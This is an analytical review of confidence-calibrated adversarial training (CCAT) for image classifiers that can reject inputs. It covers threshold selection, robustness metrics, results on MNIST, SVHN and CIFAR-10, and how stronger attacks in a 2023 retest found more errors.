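The CCAT classifier in the table has confidence 0.85 at 0 and 0.65 at ε. Since 30% of the clean inputs are at ε, a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correctly classified clean inputs must be 0.65 or lower. The classifier then accepts both points, so an attacker who swaps them gets the "wrong" answer every time. The robust error is 100%, compared with 30% for adversarial training.

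A threshold between 0.65 and 0.85 rejects everything at ε. This protects the class 2 inputs, because the attacker can only move them to where the classifier rejects them. But the attacker can still move the class 1 inputs to 0, where the classifier accepts them as class 2, so the thresholded robust error is 30%. This is the same error as with adversarial training, even though the classifier now rejects every clean example of class 1.

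No other method could do better, because an attacked 0 is identical to a genuine example of class 1. One can fairly object that "class 1" is then the right answer and the scoring rule is wrong. On that view, the example is a good argument against budgets large enough to reach other classes, but it still gives no evidence that CCAT withstands attacks.

Rejection helps when an attack is too small to turn one genuine input into another. Suppose two genuine inputs from different classes are a distance d apart. A classifier that must always answer has to switch classes somewhere between them, so it can protect both only against changes smaller than d/2. If it can also reject inputs, it can reject everything except those two, which protects both against any change smaller than d.

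*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general result with the same factor of two. Any detector that is robust to attacks at distance ε can be converted into a classifier, without a reject option, that is similarly robust at ε/2. The conversion takes too much computation to be practical, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detector defences and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. A reject option can therefore, in principle, up to double the attack distance that a defence withstands. A claim of much more than that, from an ordinary amount of data, needs testing with a stronger attack before it is credible.

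### Whether real pictures conflict in this way

Stutz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that perturbation balls containing examples of other classes "might contribute" to the drop in accuracy that adversarial training causes on CIFAR-10. Measurements by Yang and colleagues make that unlikely. These are the smallest L∞ distances they found between pictures with different labels, alongside the perturbation budgets used for CCAT.

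| Dataset | Within the training set | From test to training set | CCAT training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.03 |

The SVHN figure within the training set leaves out three of 73,257 pictures: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so the balls around two differently labelled pictures do not overlap. Larger collections would contain closer pairs, but the lost accuracy was measured on these test sets, where the conflict hardly occurs.

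Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust on such data. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the input. If the classes are at least 2r apart, changing a picture by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that the accuracy loss comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly from training pictures to test pictures. Stutz (2022) likewise finds "no inherent trade-off" in *Understanding and Improving Robustness and Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes CCAT, and points to adversarial training's severe overfitting and need for more data.

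Separation between classes doesn't by itself make the task easy. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) observes that a picture can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other examples of its own class. Assigning each picture to the nearest class works if one knows every possible picture of each class, but a training set contains only a sample.

The two-point calculation may still loosely describe what happens on CIFAR-10. A network trained on limited data cannot separate all the pictures that are separable in principle, and attacked cats may look much like clean dogs to it. Under adversarial training, those attacked cats pull the prediction towards "cat" with full weight. Under CCAT, most of them pull it only towards the uniform distribution, which lowers the confidence on dogs but leaves "dog" the most probable answer. That would explain why CCAT keeps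 more clean accuracy on data with no real conflict, but the proposition does not prove this conjecture.

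## Setting the threshold and scoring a classifier that can reject

A trained CCAT network still needs a threshold τ before it can reject inputs. Stutz and colleagues choose τ after training, using only clean images.

1. Hold out the last 1,000 pictures of the test set.
2. Run the network on them and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
3. Sort these by confidence.
4. Set τ as high as possible while at least 99% of them still have a confidence of τ or more.

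On SVHN this gives a τ of about 0.6. CCAT misclassifies 2.9% of clean SVHN pictures, so about 971 of the 1,000 should be correct. No more than nine of those may fall below the threshold, so τ is the tenth-lowest confidence among them. The group then measures clean error on 9,000 other test pictures and attacks the first 1,000.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correctly classified clean pictures that the threshold accepts, so the setting above is called "99% TPR". The 99% applies only to the held-out pictures. Because τ depends on the ten or so least confident of them, the rejection rate on new clean pictures could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. A τ of 0.6 also doesn't mean that accepted answers are right at least 60% of the time, because that depends on how well the classifier's confidence is calibrated.

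With ρ = 10, the target probability for the true class falls to 0.6 once a perturbation reaches about 6% of the budget, so CCAT should reject nearly every attacked picture, including those it would have classified correctly.

Adversarial examples play no part in choosing τ, so the share of clean images the classifier rejects is set before anyone attacks the network, and the threshold can't be tuned to the attacks its designers happened to try. Stutz and his co-authors compared CCAT with two detectors that use statistics of a network's internal activations. Those detectors had an easier test, because each one trained a separate small classifier for every threat model.

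### Why not the area under the curve

Detector papers usually vary the threshold and summarize the results. Each threshold gives a TPR and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of successful attacks that the threshold accepts. Plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a random correctly classified clean picture has higher confidence than a random successful attack.

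Two detectors with the same area under the ROC curve can let through very different shares of attacks at the same TPR. Suppose a tenth of the attacked pictures have higher confidence than every clean picture, and the rest have lower confidence than every clean picture. The area is 0.90, and 10% of the attacks pass at 99% TPR. Now suppose a tenth of the clean pictures have lower confidence than every attacked picture, and the rest have higher confidence than every attacked picture. The area is again 0.90, but a threshold that accepts 99% of clean pictures must lie within that lowest tenth, so every attack passes.

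Stutz and his co-authors argue against using the area under the ROC curve because it includes thresholds that would reject far too many clean images. In their ablation of ρ on SVHN, the CCAT network with ρ = 1 has the largest area, 0.74, but the network with ρ = 6 has the lowest thresholded robust error, despite an area of only 0.64.

The area also doesn't reflect how often attacks succeed, because it compares clean images only with successful attacks. A network that almost no attack can fool may still score poorly on it if the network makes its few mistakes with high confidence.

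Research on selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain, scores classifiers by the area under a curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes the usual curve, which plots accuracy on accepted inputs against coverage, the share of inputs accepted. A variant called AUGRC weights each result by coverage, so thresholds that accept only a few inputs count for less. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, scored adversarial training methods with AUGRC and found that several raised robust accuracy but became worse at giving their mistakes low confidence. These areas are useful when nobody knows which threshold users will choose, but less useful for CCAT, where the threshold is fixed in advance.

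### A looser threshold

Accepting only 98% or 95% of the correctly classified clean images raises τ, so the classifier rejects more attacked images. The table gives the thresholded robust error against L∞ attacks at the perturbation budget used in training.

| Network | 99% TPR | 98% TPR | 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CCAT | 7.4% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| MNIST, 50/50 adversarial training | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
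| SVHN, CCAT | 39.1% | 37.6% | 36.5% |
| SVHN, 50/50 adversarial training | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 68.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50/50 adversarial training | 62.7% | 62.7% | 61.7% |

Stutz and his co-authors conclude that the small gains do not justify rejecting up to five times as many good pictures. That is fair for CCAT on SVHN and CIFAR-10 in this table, but not everywhere. When they doubled the SVHN budget to 0.06, CCAT's error was 53.1% at 99% TPR and 44.1% at 98%, so many attacked pictures must have had a confidence just above the stricter threshold. (The main text of the paper also gives 67.9% for CIFAR-10 alongside results for 99% TPR, but its tables list that figure under 98%.)

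### What counts as an error

Standard robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack when it must classify every image. Common measures for networks that can reject inputs differ in how they count rejected images.

The numerator of the false positive rate is the number of pictures that the network classifies correctly when clean but misclassifies and accepts when attacked. By the usual definition, the denominator is the number of successful attacks, but the published figures seem to also include pictures that the network misclassifies when clean. An undefended CIFAR-10 network has a thresholded robust error of 100%, meaning every attack gets through, yet its listed false positive rate is 93.0%. The seven-point gap matches the network's error on clean pictures.

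This biases the false positive rate in favor of networks with poor clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it is 47.6% for 50/50 adversarial training and 59.9% for CCAT, a gap of 12 points. The thresholded robust error also counts accepted mistakes on clean images, and the gap on that measure is 6 points.

To compute the thresholded robust error, the evaluator runs every attack on each picture x and keeps the attacked version x̃ with the highest confidence. Let A be 1 if the classifier accepts a picture and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if it accepts the picture and gives the wrong class. Then

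$$\text{thresholded robust error}=\frac{\sum_n\max\{W(x_n),\,W(\tilde x_n)\}}{\sum_n\max\{A(x_n),\,A(\tilde x_n)\}}$$

The numerator counts pictures for which the classifier accepts and misclassifies the clean version, the attacked version, or both. The denominator counts pictures for which it accepts at least one version. If the classifier rejects the clean version but accepts and misclassifies the attacked one, the picture counts in both the numerator and the denominator. With τ = 0 the classifier accepts everything, and the formula gives the standard robust error.

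The released evaluation code picks the worst-case attack attempt for each image only if the user supplies the error values from the attacks. Otherwise it averages over all attempts, which makes the classifier look more robust.

Thresholded robust error means little unless the TPR is fixed, because a classifier could otherwise score 0% by accepting a single picture and getting it right under attack. Tramèr's robust accuracy with detection avoids this problem without a fixed TPR. It is the share of all test pictures that the classifier accepts and gets right when clean, and either gets right or rejects under every allowed attack. The remaining share is the robust error with detection. Rejecting a clean picture therefore counts as an error, but rejecting an attacked one does not, however small the change. Some later measures also penalize rejecting pictures with small changes.

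### Ten pictures

Suppose an evaluator attacks ten pictures with the following results.

| Number of pictures | Clean version | Attacked version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong, rejected | wrong, rejected |
| 1 | correct, rejected | wrong, rejected |
| 3 | correct, accepted | wrong, accepted |
| 4 | correct, accepted | wrong, rejected |
| 1 | correct, accepted | correct, accepted |

The classifier would be wrong on nine of the ten attacked pictures if it could not reject any, but with rejection only three attacks succeed. The measures give these results.

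| Measure | Pictures counted as errors | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | 9 | all 10 | 90% |
| Thresholded robust error | 3 | the 8 with an accepted version | 37.5% |
| Robust error with detection | 5 | all 10 | 50% |

The thresholded robust error leaves out the two pictures that the classifier rejects in both their clean and attacked versions. The robust error with detection counts them as errors, because the classifier did not give a correct answer on the clean version of either. The false positive rate is also 3/8 here, since the attack flips eight correctly classified pictures and the classifier accepts three of the attacked versions.

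Suppose the classifier instead accepts the clean picture that it gets wrong. The thresholded robust error rises to 4/9, or 44.4%, because the classifier now accepts four mistakes. The robust error with detection stays at 50%, because that picture already counted as an error. Rejecting clean mistakes therefore lowers only the thresholded robust error.

Among the attacked pictures alone, the classifier accepts four and gets three of those wrong, an error of 75% at 40% coverage. A risk–coverage curve for attacked inputs would include this point, and someone who compared it with the 37.5% would badly misjudge the classifier.

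The gap between 37.5% and 50% in the example is larger than usual because the classifier accepts only eight of the nine pictures it classifies correctly, a TPR of 89%. On the same pictures and attacks, the robust error with detection is never below the thresholded robust error and exceeds it by at most the share of clean pictures rejected. At 99% TPR that share is usually small. For CCAT on SVHN it is about 2%, consisting of 1% of the correctly classified pictures and some of the misclassified ones, so a thresholded robust error of 39.1% means the robust error with detection is between 39% and 41%.

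### Which figures can be compared

Two thresholded robust errors are comparable if they are measured with the same dataset, norm, budget and TPR, and if each classifier was tested against attacks designed to get past its own rejection rule. The figures for CCAT and adversarial training in the table of thresholds meet these conditions.

CCAT's thresholded results can't be compared with the standard robust accuracy on a public leaderboard, because the classifiers there must classify every input. Without a threshold, CCAT's robust error is 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on SVHN, against 61.3% and 56.9% for adversarial training. Its error is this high because its training targets are near-uniform, so a small change is enough to make a wrong class the most probable.

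Tramèr gives a conversion for papers that report only detection rates. The robust error with detection is at most the sum of the clean error, the share of clean pictures the detector rejects, and the share of attacks it misses. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, so its robust error with detection was at most 44%, provided it was tested against the strongest attacks. An area under the ROC curve alone gives no useful bound. Tramèr calls a rejected clean picture a false positive, whereas Stutz and his co-authors use the term for an attack that gets through.

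Tramèr's result that detection at distance ε is about as hard as classification at ε/2 allows a rough comparison with classifiers that never reject. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's robust accuracy with detection at 0.03 is at most 31.6%. The best ordinary classifier Tramèr found that used no extra training data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, roughly half that distance. CCAT's figure is far below 79%, so the comparison gives no reason to suspect a faulty evaluation.

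Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) retested CCAT in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* and reported a robust error with detection of 72.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.4% in 2020. They rejected 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1%, used a budget of 8/255 instead of 0.03, and ran different attacks. The small difference between the two figures therefore can't show how much any one of these changes mattered.

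The two groups' results are easier to compare on MNIST, where both used a budget of 0.3 and rejected 1% of the correctly classified clean pictures. Stutz and his co-authors measured a thresholded robust error of 7.4% for CCAT, while Chen and colleagues reported a robust error with detection of 16.8%. The change of metric can explain at most 1.3 points of the gap, from the 1% of correct pictures rejected and the 0.3% that CCAT misclassifies. The remaining eight points must come from stronger attacks or from differences between the trained networks. Chen's group attributes CCAT's weaker results to its own attacks.

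## What the original experiments found

Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with adversarial training on three datasets and under six kinds of attack, only one of which they had used in training. CCAT usually did much better against the five attacks not used in training, but results were mixed against the one that was. CCAT also lost less accuracy on clean inputs. Stronger attacks in 2023 caused more errors than the original ones, so the 2020 figures are best read as lower bounds on CCAT's error.

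### Networks and attacks

For each dataset, the group trained four ResNet-20 networks: one on clean images only, one with 50/50 adversarial training, one with 100% adversarial training, and one with CCAT at ρ = 10. The adversarial examples used to train the last three were all L∞ examples.

As in the ablation, they attacked 1,000 images from each test set and set each network's threshold at 99% TPR. For the L∞ case they used seven attacks, two that follow the network's gradients and five that need only its outputs. Including restarts, this came to 84 runs and about 48,000 search steps per image, plus 5,000 random points. Each result comes from a single trained network.

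None of these four networks had trained on the other five kinds of attack. One was an L∞ attack with a larger budget (0.4 on MNIST, 0.06 on SVHN and CIFAR-10), and three were L2, L1 and L0 attacks. The fifth was adversarial frames, which let the attacker set the pixels in the image's border to any values but not change the middle, where the object usually is. The border is two pixels wide on MNIST and three on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where it covers 348 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image.

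The group also tested networks that other researchers had trained and published. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training whose loss also penalizes any difference between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked version. Multi steepest descent (MSD) is adversarial training on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks together. At each step, the attack search makes whichever of the three types of move raises the loss most. There was no TRADES or MSD network for SVHN.

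The table gives the thresholded robust error in per cent, so lower is better. AT-50% and AT-100% stand for 50/50 and 100% adversarial training.

| Dataset and training | L∞, as in training | L∞, larger | L2 | L1 | L0 | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT-50% | 1.7 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 73.7 |
| MNIST, AT-100% | 1.7 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 62.3 |
| MNIST, CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 14.8 | 0.2 |
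| MNIST, TRADES | 4.0 | 99.9 | 44.3 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, MSD | 34.3 | 98.9 | 59.2 | 55.9 | 66.4 | 8.8 |
| SVHN, AT-50% | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 33.6 |
| SVHN, AT-100% | 48.3 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 26.0 |
| SVHN, CCAT | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AT-50% | 62.7 | 93.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AT-100% | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
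| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 36.9 | 72.1 |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 39.2 | 82.6 |

### The attack used in training

On SVHN, CCAT has the lowest error against the L∞ attack used in training, 39.1% compared with 56.0% for AT-50% and 48.3% for AT-100%. The nine-point lead over AT-100% is not very secure, because CCAT's own result moved by as much between neighbouring settings in the ablation of ρ on SVHN. The 17-point lead over AT-50% is safer.

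On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, CCAT did worse than both versions of adversarial training, by 6 to 9 points. The MNIST figure seems unstable. Stutz and colleagues reported 21.9% for CCAT with ρ = 10 in their November 2019 draft, three times the 7.4% they published in 2020. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 figures changed by less than a point between the two versions. They also shortened their confidence attack from 2,000 steps to 1,000, but that should have lowered the error on all three datasets, so they probably trained a new MNIST network. The 2023 retest found 16.8%, which is between the two figures.

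TRADES has the best result on CIFAR-10, 43.5%, which is 25 points better than CCAT's. However, its network has 46.1 million weights, while CCAT's ResNet-20 has 4.3 million and MSD's network has 11.1 million. Stutz and his co-authors suggest that TRADES may do better because its network is larger and because it trains only on adversarial examples.

Their results support the first of these reasons. They also tested the ResNet-50 that Mądry's group had published, which uses plain adversarial training and is much larger than a ResNet-20. Its error is 45.1%, close to that of TRADES and about 15 points lower than that of AT-100% in the ResNet-20. Most of TRADES's lead over CCAT therefore probably comes from the network and its training recipe, not from the TRADES loss. These experiments don't show how well CCAT would do in a network of that size.

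### Larger changes

CCAT's results against larger L∞ changes depend heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.3 to 0.4 brings the error of both versions of adversarial training to 100%, while CCAT's error rises only from 7.4% to 11.9%. On SVHN, doubling the limit raises CCAT's error from 39.1% to 53.1%, compared with 87% to 88% for adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, the same doubling of the budget raises CCAT's error to 92.4%. For both CCAT and AT-100%, only about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images that withstood the smaller budget also withstand the larger one. For CCAT on SVHN, the share is about three quarters. So on CIFAR-10, CCAT's near-uniform predictions did not extend beyond the training budget any better than adversarial training's correct ones, at least in the norm used for training. TRADES and Mądry's ResNet-50 did better than CCAT here, with errors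 of 81.0% and 84.5%.

### Other norms and frames

CCAT's best results are against the L2, L1 and L0 attacks. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, adversarial training has errors of 98% or more under L2 and L1 attacks, while CCAT's measured errors are between 29% and 59%. Larger adversarially trained networks do no better than the small ResNet-20. Mądry's ResNet-50, for example, has errors of 98.7% and 97.8% on CIFAR-10.

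L0 attacks are weaker on the colour datasets, where they may change only ten values, and even an undefended network resists some of them. CCAT still has a much lower error than AT-50%, at 3.5% against 73.6% on SVHN and 23.0% against 74.4% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, AT-100% is slightly better than CCAT, at 13.9% against 14.8%. Among attacks that neither method trained on, adversarial training in the same network beats CCAT in only one other case in the table, the larger L∞ budget on CIFAR-10.

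MSD trained on L2 and L1 attacks, but its CIFAR-10 budgets for these were 0.5 and 12, while the test used 2 and 24. The test attacks were therefore well outside its training too, so its errors of 88.5% and 68.6% are weak evidence of how well it does within its own budgets.

Frames are hard for most of the networks. On MNIST, adversarial training has an error of 62% to 74%, while CCAT and TRADES both have 0.2%. On SVHN, CCAT has 3.7% and AT-100% has 26.0%. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where CCAT fails on 66.1% of the images. Stutz and his co-authors write that CCAT beats all other approaches against frames on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-10 one of the two detectors that use internal activations also has an error of 66.1%.

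The detectors otherwise did much worse than CCAT. Against the L∞ attack used in CCAT's training, their errors were 73.0% and 91.0% on SVHN and above 94% on CIFAR-10. The researchers tested them with only two attacks, neither designed to evade the detectors, so the detectors' true errors must be at least as high.

In all of these comparisons, the attacker uses only one norm. An attacker who can choose the norm does at least as well as the best single attack. On CIFAR-10, the error is therefore at least 89% for all five networks in the table, and at least 92.4% for CCAT. CCAT's error is at least 53.1% on SVHN and 14.8% on MNIST, while the other networks' error is about 99% or more on both.

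### Errors the attacks must have missed

Comparing the attack budgets shows, without running another attack, that some of the measured errors are too low. On a colour picture, an L2 budget of 2 can change every value by 0.036, so it permits every change that the L∞ budget of 0.03 permits. The true error under the L2 budget must therefore be at least as high as under the L∞ budget.

An L2 attacker can therefore reuse any successful L∞ attack, so the true L2 error can be only slightly lower than the L∞ error. (It can be lower because the thresholded robust error divides by the number of accepted pictures, which can differ a little between attacks.) Yet CCAT's measured error is 52.2% for L2 and 68.4% for L∞ on CIFAR-10, and 29.0% and 39.1% on SVHN. The L2 attacks failed on many pictures for which an L∞ attack within the L2 budget had succeeded.

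CCAT remains well ahead of adversarial training after this correction, since AT-50% has L2 errors of 98.4% and 99.4%. But its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 19 points to two or three.

In the November 2019 draft, Stutz and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1, which does not cover the whole L∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, the error was 46.2% for CCAT and 73.9% for 50/50 adversarial training. When they doubled the budget, the measured error rose by 24 points for adversarial training but only six for CCAT. Part of that difference arose because the L2 attacks missed some of CCAT's errors.

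MNIST has a similar problem with L0 and L1. An L0 attacker may change 15 pixels by at most 1 each, so the L1 size of the change is at most 15, within the L1 budget of 18. The true L1 error must therefore be about as high as the L0 error or higher, but CCAT's measured errors are 1.8% for L1 and 14.8% for L0. TRADES and MSD also have lower errors for L1 than for L0, so the L1 attacks were probably weak in general. L1 had the fewest attacks of any norm in the paper's list, six instead of seven. If CCAT's true L1 error is at least 14.8%, its lead over AT-100% under L1 attacks falls from about 20 points to at most seven, unless better attacks also raise AT-100%'s error of 21.3%.

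### Clean accuracy without rejection

CCAT's advantage in clean accuracy does not depend on the strength of any attack. The table gives the error on clean test images when the network is not allowed to reject any.

| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4% | 3.6% | 8.3% |
| CCAT | 0.3% | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| AT-50% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| AT-100% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 19.4% |

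On CIFAR-10, CCAT's error is 1.8 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training, compared with 8.3 points higher for AT-50% and 11.1 for AT-100%. TRADES has an error of 15.2% and MSD 18.4%, despite using larger networks. On SVHN, CCAT is slightly more accurate than ordinary training.

CCAT is almost as vulnerable as an undefended classifier if it has to answer every time. With all the attacks and no rejection threshold, Stutz and colleagues measured robust errors of 96.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on SVHN, compared with 95.0% and 91.0% under the ablation's single attack.

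CCAT's robustness depends almost entirely on the confidence threshold. Under the ablation's attack, the threshold lowers CCAT's error by 32 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 52 on SVHN, compared with only 0.4 and 2 points for AT-50%. Someone who used CCAT without the threshold would therefore have much higher error under attack than with adversarial training.

### Clean accuracy with rejection

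Rejection should also reduce the error on clean pictures, because a network's mistakes tend to have lower confidence than its correct answers. Stutz and colleagues write that, with the threshold in place, CCAT's clean error is no higher than with ordinary training on all three datasets. On SVHN it is 2.1%, against 2.6% for ordinary training, and on MNIST both are 0.1%.

On CIFAR-10, whether CCAT has a lower thresholded clean error than ordinary training depends on which of two published figures is right. Ordinary training has an error of 7.4%. For CCAT, the main results give 6.7%, but the ablation and the detailed results in the supplement give 8.7% for what should be the same network. The 6.7% already appears in the main results of the November 2019 draft, so it was not a late typing error.

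The 8.7% figure is much more likely to be correct than 6.7%. No value of ρ in the ablation gave a clean error below 8.0%, and an error of 6.7% would require an unusually effective threshold. To reduce the clean error from 10.1% to 6.7% while rejecting 1% of the correct answers, the threshold would have to reject about 37% of the mistakes. To reach 8.7%, it would have to reject about 16%. By the same calculation, the threshold rejects about 13% of the mistakes for the ordinary network, 9% for AT-50% and 16% for TRADES.

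On CIFAR-10, CCAT has a clean error of 8.7% after rejection, 1.3 points worse than ordinary training. The claim that CCAT matches the accuracy of ordinary training holds only on SVHN and MNIST. CCAT is still far more accurate than AT-50%, which has a clean error of 15.5% after rejection.

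## Attacking the model to test it

Each robust error reported for CCAT counts only the mistakes an attack found, so a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. The attack most researchers would try first is nearly useless against CCAT.

### Wrong answers that the threshold rejects

The standard attack, PGD on the cross-entropy loss, does not distinguish between confident and unconfident mistakes. CCAT's predicted probabilities are nearly uniform a short distance from a clean image, so the attack easily changes the label. But the MNIST network has a confidence threshold of 0.85, so it rejects nearly all of these images.

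Stutz and colleagues list their results separately for each type of attack. These are the figures for the MNIST network at the training budget of 0.3.

| Attack on the CCAT network | Robust error without a threshold | Thresholded robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacks that use only the network's outputs | 82.4% | 0.3% |
| Confidence-maximising attack | 45.9% | 7.1% |

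The cross-entropy attack is the most successful attack without the threshold but the least successful with it. It changes the label of every picture, but the error after rejection is 0.2%, the same as on clean pictures. Even fifty restarts of 200 steps each added no accepted mistakes. Testing with this attack alone would have made the defence look almost perfect.

The confidence attack changes fewer labels because it maximizes the probability of a wrong class, whether or not the label changes. Its objective is much higher when the true class has probability 0.50 and a wrong class 0.45 than when the label has changed but every class is near 0.1.

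The cross-entropy attack can be stronger than the confidence attack against adversarially trained networks. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it raised the error of a network trained with 100% adversarial training to 100%, while the confidence attack reached only 46.9%. A fair comparison therefore runs both attacks on both the adversarially trained and the confidence-calibrated network, as Stutz's group did.

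Other classifiers with a reject option have the same problem. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, looks only for a changed label and returns the clean picture when it fails. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, a CIFAR-10 network with a learned rejection score reaches 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack without rejection and 84.3% with a threshold at 95% TPR. Chen and colleagues trained a smaller network by the same method, attacked both its classification and its rejection score, and measured a robust accuracy with detection of 48.8%. The networks and the measures differ, but the 35-point gap between 84.3% and 48.8% most likely comes from the difference in attacks.

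### Searching for confident mistakes

Stutz and colleagues' test attack and training attack both maximize the highest probability of any wrong class, using the same momentum and backtracking. The training attack takes 40 steps, while the test attack takes 1,000 smaller ones, and they ran it from the clean image and from ten random points. They also used this objective in the five attacks that rely only on the network's outputs.

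An ablation on SVHN measured how much each part of the search contributes. The figures are thresholded robust errors at the training budget, and every search maximises confidence in a wrong class.

| Search | CCAT | 50/50 adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps from the clean picture | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| 200 steps from the clean picture | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 steps from the clean picture | 22.8% | 49.9% |
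| 2,000 steps from the clean picture | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| 2,000 steps from a random point | 5.2% | 51.8% |
| 300 steps, no backtracking | 2.6% | 38.1% |
| 300 steps, no backtracking or momentum | 2.6% | 30.8% |

An attack with 40 steps finds about three quarters of the mistakes that one with 2,000 steps finds in an adversarially trained network, but only about a sixth in a CCAT network. Stutz and his co-authors considered 200 steps sufficient for adversarially trained networks, but CCAT's error is 5.0% after 200 steps and more than four times that after 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network's error is already 60.9% after 40 steps and does not rise with more steps.

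Without backtracking, the attack on CCAT fails almost completely. Its 2.6% is close to the network's 2.1% error on clean pictures.

The starting point matters just as much. Against adversarial training, the attack works slightly better from a random start than from the clean picture, but against CCAT a random start cuts the error it finds from 23.3% to 5.2%. This is probably because CCAT's training targets fall from the correct label to nearly uniform within the first fifth of the budget. Close to the clean picture, the probabilities still change quickly, so the attack can follow the gradient towards a wrong class. Half of the random starts lie beyond half the budget, where training has made the probabilities almost flat and the gradient is of little use to the attack.

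The error hardly changes between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which shows only that this one search has converged. With all the attacks combined, the error on the same network was 39.1%.

### Hard to attack or robust?

The best single attack run against CCAT on SVHN gave an error of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for the worst case over all 84 runs. For 50/50 adversarial training, the best run gave 52.1% and the worst case was 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is more difficult to "crack".

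The network is clearly difficult to attack, but it is robust only if it has few mistakes, and its mistakes may just be difficult to find.

The spread of results suggests that CCAT's mistakes are hard to find. The runs against adversarial training mostly succeeded on the same pictures, so they probably missed few mistakes. Against CCAT, the four next-best runs each gave an error between 12.5% and 13.7%, but the combined error was nearly three times as high, so the runs must have succeeded on different pictures. More runs would probably have found more mistakes.

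Counting all 84 runs also overstates the effort, because 50 of them were restarts of the cross-entropy attack, which did much worse against CCAT than against adversarial training in every norm. Only 11 runs used the gradient of wrong-class confidence, and one of those was far more successful than any other.

Using nearly the same search for training and testing is also a problem, because the mistakes that survive training are the ones this type of search tends to miss, and a longer version is likely to miss many of them too. Stutz and his co-authors partly recognise this, writing that the attack needs more steps, momentum and backtracking because the objective is more complex for CCAT than for adversarial training.

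Real attackers also have to search for inputs that fool the network, so a network that is difficult to search is harder to fool with a poor method. But once someone invents a better method, anyone can run it.

### The 2023 retest

Chen and colleagues tested this by training their own CCAT networks and attacking them. They used both the confidence attack from Stutz's group, with its original test settings, and an attack of their own. Their attack runs a separate search for each wrong class, maximising the logarithm of that class's probability. It tries three step sizes, takes 200 steps per search from several starting points, and keeps the best result for each picture.

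Running a separate search for each wrong class probably matters a lot. Suppose the probability of "cat" can reach at most 0.3, while "dog" can reach 0.95 in a different direction. A single search for the highest probability of any wrong class may climb towards "cat" and stop there, because backtracking rejects every step that lowers the maximum. A search for "dog" tracks only the probability of "dog", so it can accept steps that make "cat" less likely.

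The step sizes probably matter too. The original test attack moves each value by at most 0.001 per step and divides the step by 1.1 after each failure, so 24 failures reduce it to a tenth. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the new attack included steps of 0.01, about a third of the training budget. Steps that large can cross a flat region in a few moves.

The logarithm is less likely to make a difference. It increases with the probability, so taking it does not change the sign of any pixel's gradient, and these searches usually follow only the signs. It could help where a probability is so close to zero that its gradient rounds to zero. Chen's group did not test the three changes separately, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

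The table gives robust accuracy with detection, so higher is better. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of correctly classified clean pictures on MNIST and 5% on the other two datasets. The last two columns show networks trained with adversarial training and TRADES, which also use a confidence threshold, under the combination of AutoAttack and the new attack.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | CCAT, 2020 attack | CCAT, 2023 attack | Adversarial training | TRADES |
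|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (training budget) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (training budget) | 64.1% | 45.3% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
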